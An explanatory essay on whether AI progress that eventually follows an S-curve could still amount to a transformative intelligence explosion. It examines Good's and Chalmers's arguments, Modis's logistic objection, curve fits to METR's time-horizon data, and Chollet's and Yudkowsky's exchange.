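# Whether an Intelligence Explosion That Levels Off Would Still Transform the World

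## The intelligence explosion and the S-curve objection

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast AI progress, caused by AI systems helping with the research that produces better AI systems. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. A common objection is that rapid growth never lasts. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply exponentially at first, but their growth slows as they run out of room, so the full curve is shaped like an S. This is called the logistic objection, after the logistic curve, the standard mathematical S-curve. People who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion usually grant that progress will level off at some point, but they reply that people living through it would still experience an explosion if it leveled off far above human ability.

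### Good's argument

The argument got its classic form from a British mathematician, I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It fills one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about neurons, memory and meaning, and it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
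2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and could repeat the step.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

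Good left the fourth step implicit. The third follows almost by definition, but it is doubtful whether anyone can build the first such machine and whether each generation of machines can achieve the next improvement. On the first doubt, Good reported that B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if such a machine were possible at all, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. Good was guessing that progress would not naturally stop at human level, and gave no calculation to support this.

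He thought all this would probably happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his expectation that the machine would be a very large artificial neural net, taught partly by reinforcement, has held up fairly well.

Later papers have made the idea more precise. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to intelligence far above human level, so the height reached is part of the definition. This report uses the term for the process itself, whether or not it later levels off, and leaves open how high intelligence rises. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides the loop by whether AI systems improve their software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because training a new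 model takes less time than building a factory.

### Four ways to grow

Let A stand for some measure of AI ability, and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. Under linear growth the speed never changes:

dA/dt = k

Under exponential growth the speed is proportional to the amount already there:

dA/dt = gA

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, uses the example of a bank account that earns 1% interest. Each year the bank adds 1% of the current balance, so the balance always takes the same time to double.

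Hyperbolic growth is faster again. In its simplest form the speed rises with the square of the amount:

dA/dt = kA²

Now each doubling takes less time than the last. If A starts at 1 and k is one tenth per year, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third fifteen months. At the end of year ten the formula gives infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some factor outside the model takes over first. But the hyperbola may still fit well while ability grows by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which is enough to make the model useful.

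Logistic growth adds a brake to the exponential:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

K is the level at which A stops rising. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracketed term is close to 1 and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. As A nears K, the bracketed term shrinks towards zero, and so does growth.

An epidemic shows why growth on an S-curve slows. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses it as the textbook example of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Suppose everyone in a town of 10,000 eventually catches a disease and stays infectious, and each case infects 0.2 others a day when nearly everyone is still healthy. At 100 cases, the town has about 20 new cases a day. At 5,000 cases, half the people they meet are already infected, but so many more people are spreading the disease that there are 500 new cases a day. At 9,900 cases, the rate is back to about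 20 a day because hardly anyone is left to infect.

The peak at 5,000 is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. On a logistic curve, this point is always at half the ceiling. The ceiling here is the town's population, which a doctor could look up before the outbreak, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

### Two forecasts under one name

The word "singularity" now covers several claims about the future of technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, divides them into three schools. One, which Yudkowsky associates with the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. It makes no particular claim about growth, unlike the other two schools, which people often confuse with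 each other.

Yudkowsky calls one of them "Accelerating Change". Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extends historical trends into the future. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years before 1950, every two years over the next decade and a half, and every year after that. By extending the curve, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the processing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

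Kurzweil said that every particular technology follows an S-curve, and that Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would run out by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over each time an old one flattens, so overall growth stays exponential. He did not expect this growth to approach the limits set by matter and energy during the twenty-first century, though he thought they would become an issue within a couple of centuries.

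The "Intelligence Explosion" school, whose advocates include Good and Yudkowsky, argues that because minds produce technology, technology that produces better minds would create a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress need not follow a smooth exponential or match any earlier trend. Yudkowsky points out that this forecast conflicts with extrapolations of Moore's law when both are stated strongly. Anyone who extends Moore's law through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 assumes that the new minds would not change the pace of research, while the feedback forecast holds that they would. Yudkowsky also included a ceiling in his claim, saying that ability surges to orders of magnitude above human level "before it hits physical limits".

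The schools overlap. Kurzweil's essay also imagines enhanced scientists who invent ways to enhance themselves further, which is a feedback loop. But the schools rely on different evidence. A trend forecast rests on the shape of a past curve, so a bend in the curve casts doubt on it. To cast the same doubt on a feedback forecast, a critic has to find something that would stop the loop.

The logistic objection began as an attack on the trend forecasts, and its best-known author is Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting firm. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2012) holds that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and then estimates how much growth remains. By the time a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, a gap most observers would notice. A trend that still looks exponential therefore has at least a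 sevenfold rise ahead. For the upper limit, Modis compares growth to a tree seedling. A seedling less than a tenth of the tree's final height is vulnerable to rabbits, and he argues that a growth process below a tenth of its final size similarly cannot have a serious impact on society. He concludes that a trend people already feel has perhaps a tenfold rise to come (fourteenfold in one of his historical cases, American oil production), which he considers too little to be alarming. This conclusion depends on the seedling analogy, since nothing in the logistic equation ties impact on society to a fraction of the ceiling. An earlier synopsis, *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis 2011), concedes that a few centimetres might seem unimaginably large to a cell in the seedling's root, but calls the cell's point of view distorted. If the ceiling for AI is very high, however, we are in the cell's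 position, and growth that is small relative to the ceiling could still be enormous to us.

Others have since applied the objection to the feedback loop itself, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on an effective altruism forum, is one example. Its author concedes that a limit reached only after AI has used up the universe would come "a bit too late for us", so the argument rests on five nearer constraints, including the supply of training data and the slowness of real experiments. The post claims that these would take effect at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". One commenter agreed that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level.

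### Human level and transformative

Human level means roughly the ability of one person across most cognitive tasks, and it matters which person. A median adult and a leading mathematician are far apart on some tasks, so an AI can surpass one long before the other. Good set his threshold above the cleverest person alive. The forum post's ceiling is a very intelligent human who holds all of human knowledge. No such human exists, so even this sceptical ceiling is above any actual expert, at least in breadth.

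Phrases like "ten times human level" also mean nothing until someone names the scale. Forethought gives chess as an example. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that gives the odds of winning. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress is linear in Elo but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is more correct. For intelligence in general, there is no agreed basic measure.

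Under the other standard, AI is transformative if it changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system could in principle meet this standard without being superhuman at anything, for instance if it were cheap and widely used. A brilliant system that nobody used would not meet it.

AI progress could level off and still transform the world, even by the figures in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. Modis puts AI near the top of a bell-shaped curve of change, with the next great cluster of innovations around 2050 and diminishing returns from then on. He estimates how much complexity each historical milestone added by dividing a constant by the number of years until the next milestone. That gap is 103 years for the industrial revolution and 28 for the Internet, so by this formula the Internet added nearly four times as much complexity,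 and he expects AI to add more than the Internet did. The ratio is weak evidence, because the formula treats all milestones as equally important and so gives a high score to any event that another soon follows. Still, Modis's own estimates give him little basis for inferring from a coming slowdown that AI will change little.

### Whether, how high and how fast

Most versions of this dispute mix three questions. One is whether progress levels off at all, and hardly anyone disputes that it would. The explosion Yudkowsky describes ends at physical limits, Kurzweil expected saturation eventually, and Forethought considers an S-curve a likely shape for the whole process.

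The logistic equation does not determine how high the ceiling, K, is. The curve is an S whether K is twice human level or a million times human level, so the slogan that the Astral Codex Ten essay complains about, "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids", is true in both cases.

The speed of the climb depends mainly on the growth rate g. A logistic curve takes about 9.2/g to rise from 1% of its ceiling to 99%. Suppose that human level, on some agreed scale, is the 1% mark. If g is 0.1 per year, the climb to 99 times human level takes about 92 years, long enough for several generations to adjust their laws and working lives. If g is 3 per year, it takes about three years. Both curves have the same ceiling, and they have the same shape once the time axis is rescaled.

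A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to past data answers all three questions at once, because choosing that curve means assuming that progress will level off, and the fit gives values for both K and g. This convenience probably explains much of the confusion.

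## What a fitted S-curve can and cannot show

Fitting a logistic curve produces a value for the ceiling even when the data contain almost no information about it, as is usual early in a period of growth. Very different ceilings then fit the data about equally well, so the data cannot show which is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

### Two ceilings, one curve

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and grow logistically at a rate of 1 per year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000. The solution of the logistic equation in this case is

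A(t) = K eᵗ / (K − 1 + eᵗ)

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 1,000,000 | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 288 | 403 | 403 |
| 8 | 749 | 2,972 | 2,981 |
| 10 | 957 | 21,552 | 22,026 |

After four years the two curves stand at 51.8 and 54.6, a gap of about 5%, although one ceiling is a thousand times the other. The lower curve reaches its inflection point at 6.9 years and the higher one at 13.8 years. By year eight the curves differ by a factor of four and are easy to tell apart, but by then the lower one has already passed its inflection point.

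A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by almost exactly A/K, the fraction of the ceiling K that growth has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the curve is 5% below the exponential. All the evidence about K lies in this shortfall, so a small error in measuring it produces a large error in the estimated ceiling. If the true shortfall is 10% and is measured to within five percentage points either way, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 times the present level. Real cases are harder because the forecaster must also estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate looks much like a slightly lower ceiling.

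This arithmetic supports Modis's minimum of a sevenfold rise, provided the measurements are good, but the same data give no maximum.

### The dispute over METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to find the bend in AI progress uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they estimated how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

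METR considered a logistic curve for this trend and rejected it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons. One is that growth has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit such data as well as an exponential does. The better reason is the identification problem. On the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

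Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagreed. The three, all at the University of Pennsylvania, took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art at their release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is a model's time horizon, d its release date, γ the ceiling, and σ the standard sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They did not dwell on the ceiling this implies, but it is easy to bound. The curve reaches half its ceiling on the inflection date. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 must level off below about five hours.

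The sigmoid fit much better than METR's exponential when measured by mean squared error, which was 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for the exponential. The sigmoid typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, and the exponential by about 18.

Ge and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison. They scored both curves on the data used to fit them, which favours the sigmoid because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. They also fitted the sigmoid to minimise squared error in raw time, the measure used in the comparison, whereas METR's exponential minimises squared error in the logarithm of time.

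Whether a curve is fitted in raw time or in logarithms changes which errors count most. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so a curve that puts it at 8 is wrong by a factor of two but misses by only 4 minutes, or 16 when squared. A curve that misses GPT-5's horizon by a tenth is off by about 14 minutes, or nearly 190 when squared. The GPT-5 error therefore counts about twelve times as much as the GPT-4 error in raw time, but only about a fiftieth as much in logarithms.

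A curve fitted in raw time therefore mostly fits the last few models. Their horizons rose almost in a straight line, and a sigmoid is straightest in the middle, so the fit placed the inflection point among them. The five years of growth before that had very little influence on its position.

Logarithms suit these data better because the errors in time horizons are multiplicative. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's figures, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

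### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a bend. They split a model's ability into two parts: what the base model can do, and what it gains from training to reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI introduced such training with its o1 model, which it previewed in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b and r are sigmoids in the release date, and r applies only to models that use reasoning. Fitted to METR's data, the base-model sigmoid has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid on 6 June 2026. On this account, larger models and more training data drove growth until the cost became prohibitive. Reasoning then drove growth as gains from base models were flattening, and the two together looked like one exponential.

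They proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is a product of k sigmoids with inflection points at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

1. Before time zero, all k factors grow almost exponentially at rate 1, so the product grows like eᵏˣ.
2. Between time zero and the last inflection point, the product is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). Its growth rate is about k − x/α, which falls by 1 each time another factor flattens.
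3. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

With many factors, the growth rate falls so gradually in the middle period that a short stretch of the curve could look exponential.

However, the theorem takes k as given, and the two sides disagree about k. Kurzweil got a lasting exponential out of S-curves by assuming that new ones would keep arriving. If each new technology eventually multiplies ability by ten, and one arrives every two years, ability grows tenfold every two years for as long as new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has the plateau "baked in" unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They leave it to people with knowledge of the field to judge how likely that is.

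The model's errors also show that such scores mean little when curves are fitted to different targets. The product of sigmoids had an error of 203.69, far worse than the single sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons. When they replaced the two sigmoids with exponentials, the error rose to 2,874.67, which they took as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible. But METR's own exponential is a special case of that second model, with γ₂ set to zero, and its error was 339.93, less than an eighth as large. The fitting procedure didn't select that curve because it was optimising the fit to individual task outcomes, not horizons.

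### What METR measured next

The single sigmoid failed eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, 9 February 2026, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above the ceiling the sigmoid implied. An earlier sign that the sigmoid might fail came in December, when METR published a figure for Claude Opus 4.5, a model missing from the fit. Cotra puts its horizon at about five hours.

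The comparison is imperfect because METR had by then moved to a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. A METR research note from March 2026 also describes a modelling mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Only a much larger distortion would bring 12 hours below five.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a set with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now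 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

These figures also count against the product of sigmoids, although its forecast flattens later, after staying close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes gives a little over four hours by that date, so a curve that flattened soon afterwards would end up far below a working week. The second-hand reports and the change of tasks could make the exact figure wrong, but hardly by that much.

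METR's original exponential also did badly, because growth sped up. Extended to November 2026, its seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of under seven hours, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the horizon on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 on. Cotra, who works at METR, allowed for some acceleration and still guessed low. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she thought that was much too conservative.

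The strongest current sceptical case is about what the horizon measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter, and that OpenAI's grew more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. The failure of their curve does not refute that modest claim. It counts more against the version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, which changed the preprint's title from a question to the statement *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

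### Plateaus called too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten ranks the Pennsylvania fit first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second are official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting that installations would level off while they kept growing at the same rate. Third are United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing when it did not. Alexander accepts that all these trends must flatten eventually, and thinks South Korea's birth rate may already have done so. He objects that forecasters keep assuming the flattening will begin right when they make their forecasts.

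Three hand-picked failures show that people can call a plateau too early, but not how often they do. A sceptic could easily list just as many exponentials that someone extended too far. Alexander himself gives an example of a real plateau, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, and then levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. But he points out that an engineer could have calculated a ramjet's top speed, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay for its successor. Neither would have needed to fit a curve to past records.

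For people who do not claim to understand what drives a trend, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law: expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer has no grounds for thinking that now is a special moment in the trend's life. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point between its start and its end, the share of its life already over is a random number between 0 and 1. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 makes the trend seven years old. It will end within two years only if its total life is under nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it is already over. The chance of that is

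1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years. (Alexander says it should last that long "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean of this distribution is infinite.)

The weak point is the assumption about the present moment, which amounts to assuming that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of surviving from age 7 to age t is 7/t. Alexander says he does not know what this would mean for AI. Other assumptions give very different answers. If trends of this kind were equally likely to end at any age up to ten years, one that had survived for seven would have a 67% chance of ending within the next two. That could roughly hold if the trend were using up a limited stock of money or data. If instead the risk of ending were the same every year, the trend's age would have no bearing on how long it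 had left.

The answer also depends on which trend is used. The trend in AI progress since 2019 is seven years old, but the faster doubling dates only from 2023. By May 2026 the faster trend was about 3.4 years old, and the same rule gives it a 37% chance of ending within two years. Choosing a starting date means judging where the curve last changed shape, so the rule runs into the same problem as curve-fitting.

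Still, the calculation is a useful check on anyone who is sure the bend is near. Two more years of growth would be enough to matter, because the time horizon would rise about thirteenfold if it doubled every 196 days and nearly fiftyfold if it doubled every 131 days.

Alexander asks critics who reject the default to say what will slow AI down, considering factors such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. Some have done so. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from February 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Presumably, spending on reinforcement learning could grow much faster than the whole budget only while it was a small part of it. The doubling time reported in November still works out at about tenfold growth a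 year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. But the post gives a cause that others can check and dispute before growth slows.

### The same limit on exponential fits

The sceptics are right that an exponential fit proves no more about the far future than a logistic one does. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, and if ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 fit the data about equally well, an infinite one will too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, do not challenge the finding that growth has been exponential so far. They note that METR's method does not use release dates when it estimates each horizon, so the exponential is not built into the method. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another statistical reanalysis, reaches the conclusion in its title, and no reanalysis of past horizons could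 rule out a bend in the curve a few years ahead.

It would also be hard to see a plateau coming from the data. If the time horizon had been doubling every 131 days and is now at a tenth of its ceiling, growth would have slowed by only a tenth, to one doubling every 146 days. That slowdown would be undetectable, because the 95% confidence interval around METR's 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. The inflection point would be about fourteen months away.

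## Why the feedback argument does not depend on a trend

Past data cannot settle whether AI progress will level off soon, so the case for an intelligence explosion has to rest on the feedback loop itself. That case has four premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do it better.
3. For a good while, each improvement speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the next one slows it down.
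4. There is a lot of room above the level at which the loop starts.

If all four conditions hold, ability rises faster and faster until one of them fails. None of them concerns past growth rates, so they could all hold even if AI had improved slowly and irregularly so far. Even perfectly exponential progress since 2019 would not prove that they hold, because human researchers did most of the work behind it.

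### What each objection denies

| Objection | What it denies |
|---|---|
| AI systems lack the judgement to pick good research problems | AI can do AI research |
| A cleverer system need not be a better designer of AI | Better AI does it better |
| Ideas get harder to find, or slow experiments and scarce chips hold research up | Gains outrun difficulty |
| Nothing can be much more able than a clever human | There is room above |
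| All growth ends | None of the four |

The last row is the usual logistic objection, that one of the premises will eventually stop holding. This is consistent with the argument. To challenge the conclusion, a critic must also argue that growth will end soon or at a low level, and the reasons for that come from the other rows.

More careful sceptics do give such reasons. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the field, sums up their position in three claims: models that train on their own output without outside signal get worse, limits on computing power and physics may rule out faster-than-exponential growth, and current systems lack research taste. The review adds that none of these claims limits what people could achieve by directing AI systems that improve themselves only within bounds.

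Opinions differ on how far and how fast ability must rise to count as an explosion. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, points out that Good was concerned with how the explosion starts, and sets the threshold at 100 to 1,000 times human level. If the full 1,000-fold gain were in speed of thought, an AI could go from school physics to inventing relativity in a day. Loosemore would accept even a century-long climb to that level as an explosion of sorts. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is stricter about speed. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold. He treats this as too slow for what people usually mean by an explosion, though twenty years is shorter than most working lives.

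### Chalmers's version and its obstacles

Chalmers set out the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be human-level AI, that AI+ will follow from it, and that AI++ will follow from AI+, unless something prevents these systems from using their abilities. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

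The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the series. The word "always" makes the thesis stronger than it needs to be, and any ceiling would refute it. Chalmers therefore offered a weaker version, which has to hold only until the series reaches superintelligence.

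He also listed three "structural obstacles", any of which would stop the explosion:

- **Limits in intelligence space.** Humans may already be at or near the highest level of intelligence possible. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper bound so recently.
- **Failure of takeoff.** Higher levels may exist, but humans may be unable to build the first system that surpasses them.
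- **Diminishing returns.** A 10% increase may lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. He considered this perhaps the most serious of the three.

So a ceiling was already a recognised way for the argument to fail. Diminishing returns would also produce a ceiling, and it could be a low one even if intelligence itself had no upper limit. In Chalmers's example, the steps halve each time, and the series levels off about 21% above its starting point. If each step were instead only 1% smaller than the one before (10%, then 9.9%, then 9.8%), the series would level off at about 17,000 times its starting point.

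The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close to the logistic objection in a symposium on Chalmers's paper, where he argued that a series of exponentially shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each generation to beat the last by at least a fixed amount, which excludes such a series. This answers McDermott's formal point but leaves open whether real AI systems would meet that requirement. Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

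His own evidence for the thesis is thin. He observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad's objection that this evidence is "local rather than global" seems right, because it comes from one moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. It also seems unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, so the example is weak evidence about a chain of designers.

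Chalmers had a fallback argument that relies less on the thesis. Even if AI systems could not become much cleverer than people, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

He also considered obstacles outside the loop. Programming ability might explode without improving other abilities, or people might decide not to build the next system, which he thought was the most likely way for the process to stop. He noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expected the available energy to last for many generations of AI+.

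### A mechanism nobody has measured

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the feedback argument is no better than extrapolating a trend. The argument predicts an explosion only if certain quantities are large enough. Nobody has measured those quantities well, and the available estimates come from the same historical data that people use to fit trends.

The feedback argument largely does not depend on a trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the feedback loop in detail, but its figure for how fast AI takes over research tasks comes partly from METR's time horizons, so its forecast would change if that trend did. Its other main input is the rate at which software becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most past software progress might have come from better data, and that much of the measured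 gain might come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. An AI improving its software on a fixed stock of chips might not be able to repeat those gains.

Another important unknown is how far good ideas can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of "no good estimate" for this and looks to other parts of the economy instead. Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate's data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

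Better measurements would help only to a limited extent. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that no finite stretch of data can reveal whether growth is heading for a mathematical singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because stronger growth later can make up for weak growth earlier. An explosion that levels off has an easier condition to meet, since gains need to outpace difficulty only between today's level and whatever level is enough to matter, but that range also lies in the future.

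This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that the loop will explode. But it doesn't support the logistic objection, since no one has measured a ceiling either. A mechanism still has one advantage over a trend. If two companies' models have improved at the same rate, but one company is about to hand its research over to AI, extrapolation gives both the same forecast, while the feedback argument gives them different forecasts and shows what an observer would need to measure to find out which approach is right.

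Defenders of the feedback argument can explain away any slowdown by blaming some missing input. The argument is worth more than a trend only if they list the results that would count against it.

### Chollet and the record of science

To get around the missing measurements, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, proposed looking at self-improving systems that already exist. His main example is science. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, while understanding advanced at a roughly steady pace. He judged that physics made no more progress between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

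He illustrated this with a simulation of a field containing 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that one person can make in a career. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet then modelled an AI that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next but is worth less than the last by a constant factor. The total value of the discoveries is therefore finite, so progress eventually levels off. As with Chalmers's shrinking steps, the height of the plateau depends on how quickly the value falls, and Chollet had no data on that. He conceded that with enough big discoveries available, progress could be "locally exponential" at the start, and a defender of an explosion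 that levels off claims little more than this.

His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* extended the comparison to robot manufacturing, military empires and personal investing, all of which use their own output to grow. He argued that in each case other parts of the system become bottlenecks and opponents react, so improvement in practice is linear or S-shaped. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) still cites him as a leading critic.

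The record of science is real evidence, but it tells us about only half of the loop. Let P be the progress made so far in a field and R the research effort, and suppose each further step takes exponentially more effort than the last:

dP/dt = R · exp(−cP)

Here c measures how quickly research gets harder. If society increases R exponentially at rate g, the solution is steady progress at a speed of g/c, which matches Chollet's picture of science. Now close the loop, so that progress itself multiplies the research effort by exp(bP), starting from R₀:

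dP/dt = R₀ · exp((b − c)P)

Progress now speeds up if b is larger than c and slows down if b is smaller. Economists call the ratio b/c the returns to research, r. We can learn about c from the history of physics, but very little about b, because discovering a particle does not produce more physicists. Better AI software, however, adds research labour, because the same chips can then run more or better AI researchers.

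### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tested whether Chollet's arguments rule out an explosion and did not try to prove that one will happen.

Chollet had argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that most of those problems have no pattern in them, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He gives the example of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of another head at

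(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of heads of about two thirds. It can learn any bias, and it loses almost no accuracy if the coin turns out to be fair. So some methods are more general than others in our world, and the theorem sets no useful limit on AI. How much more general a machine could be than a human is a separate question.

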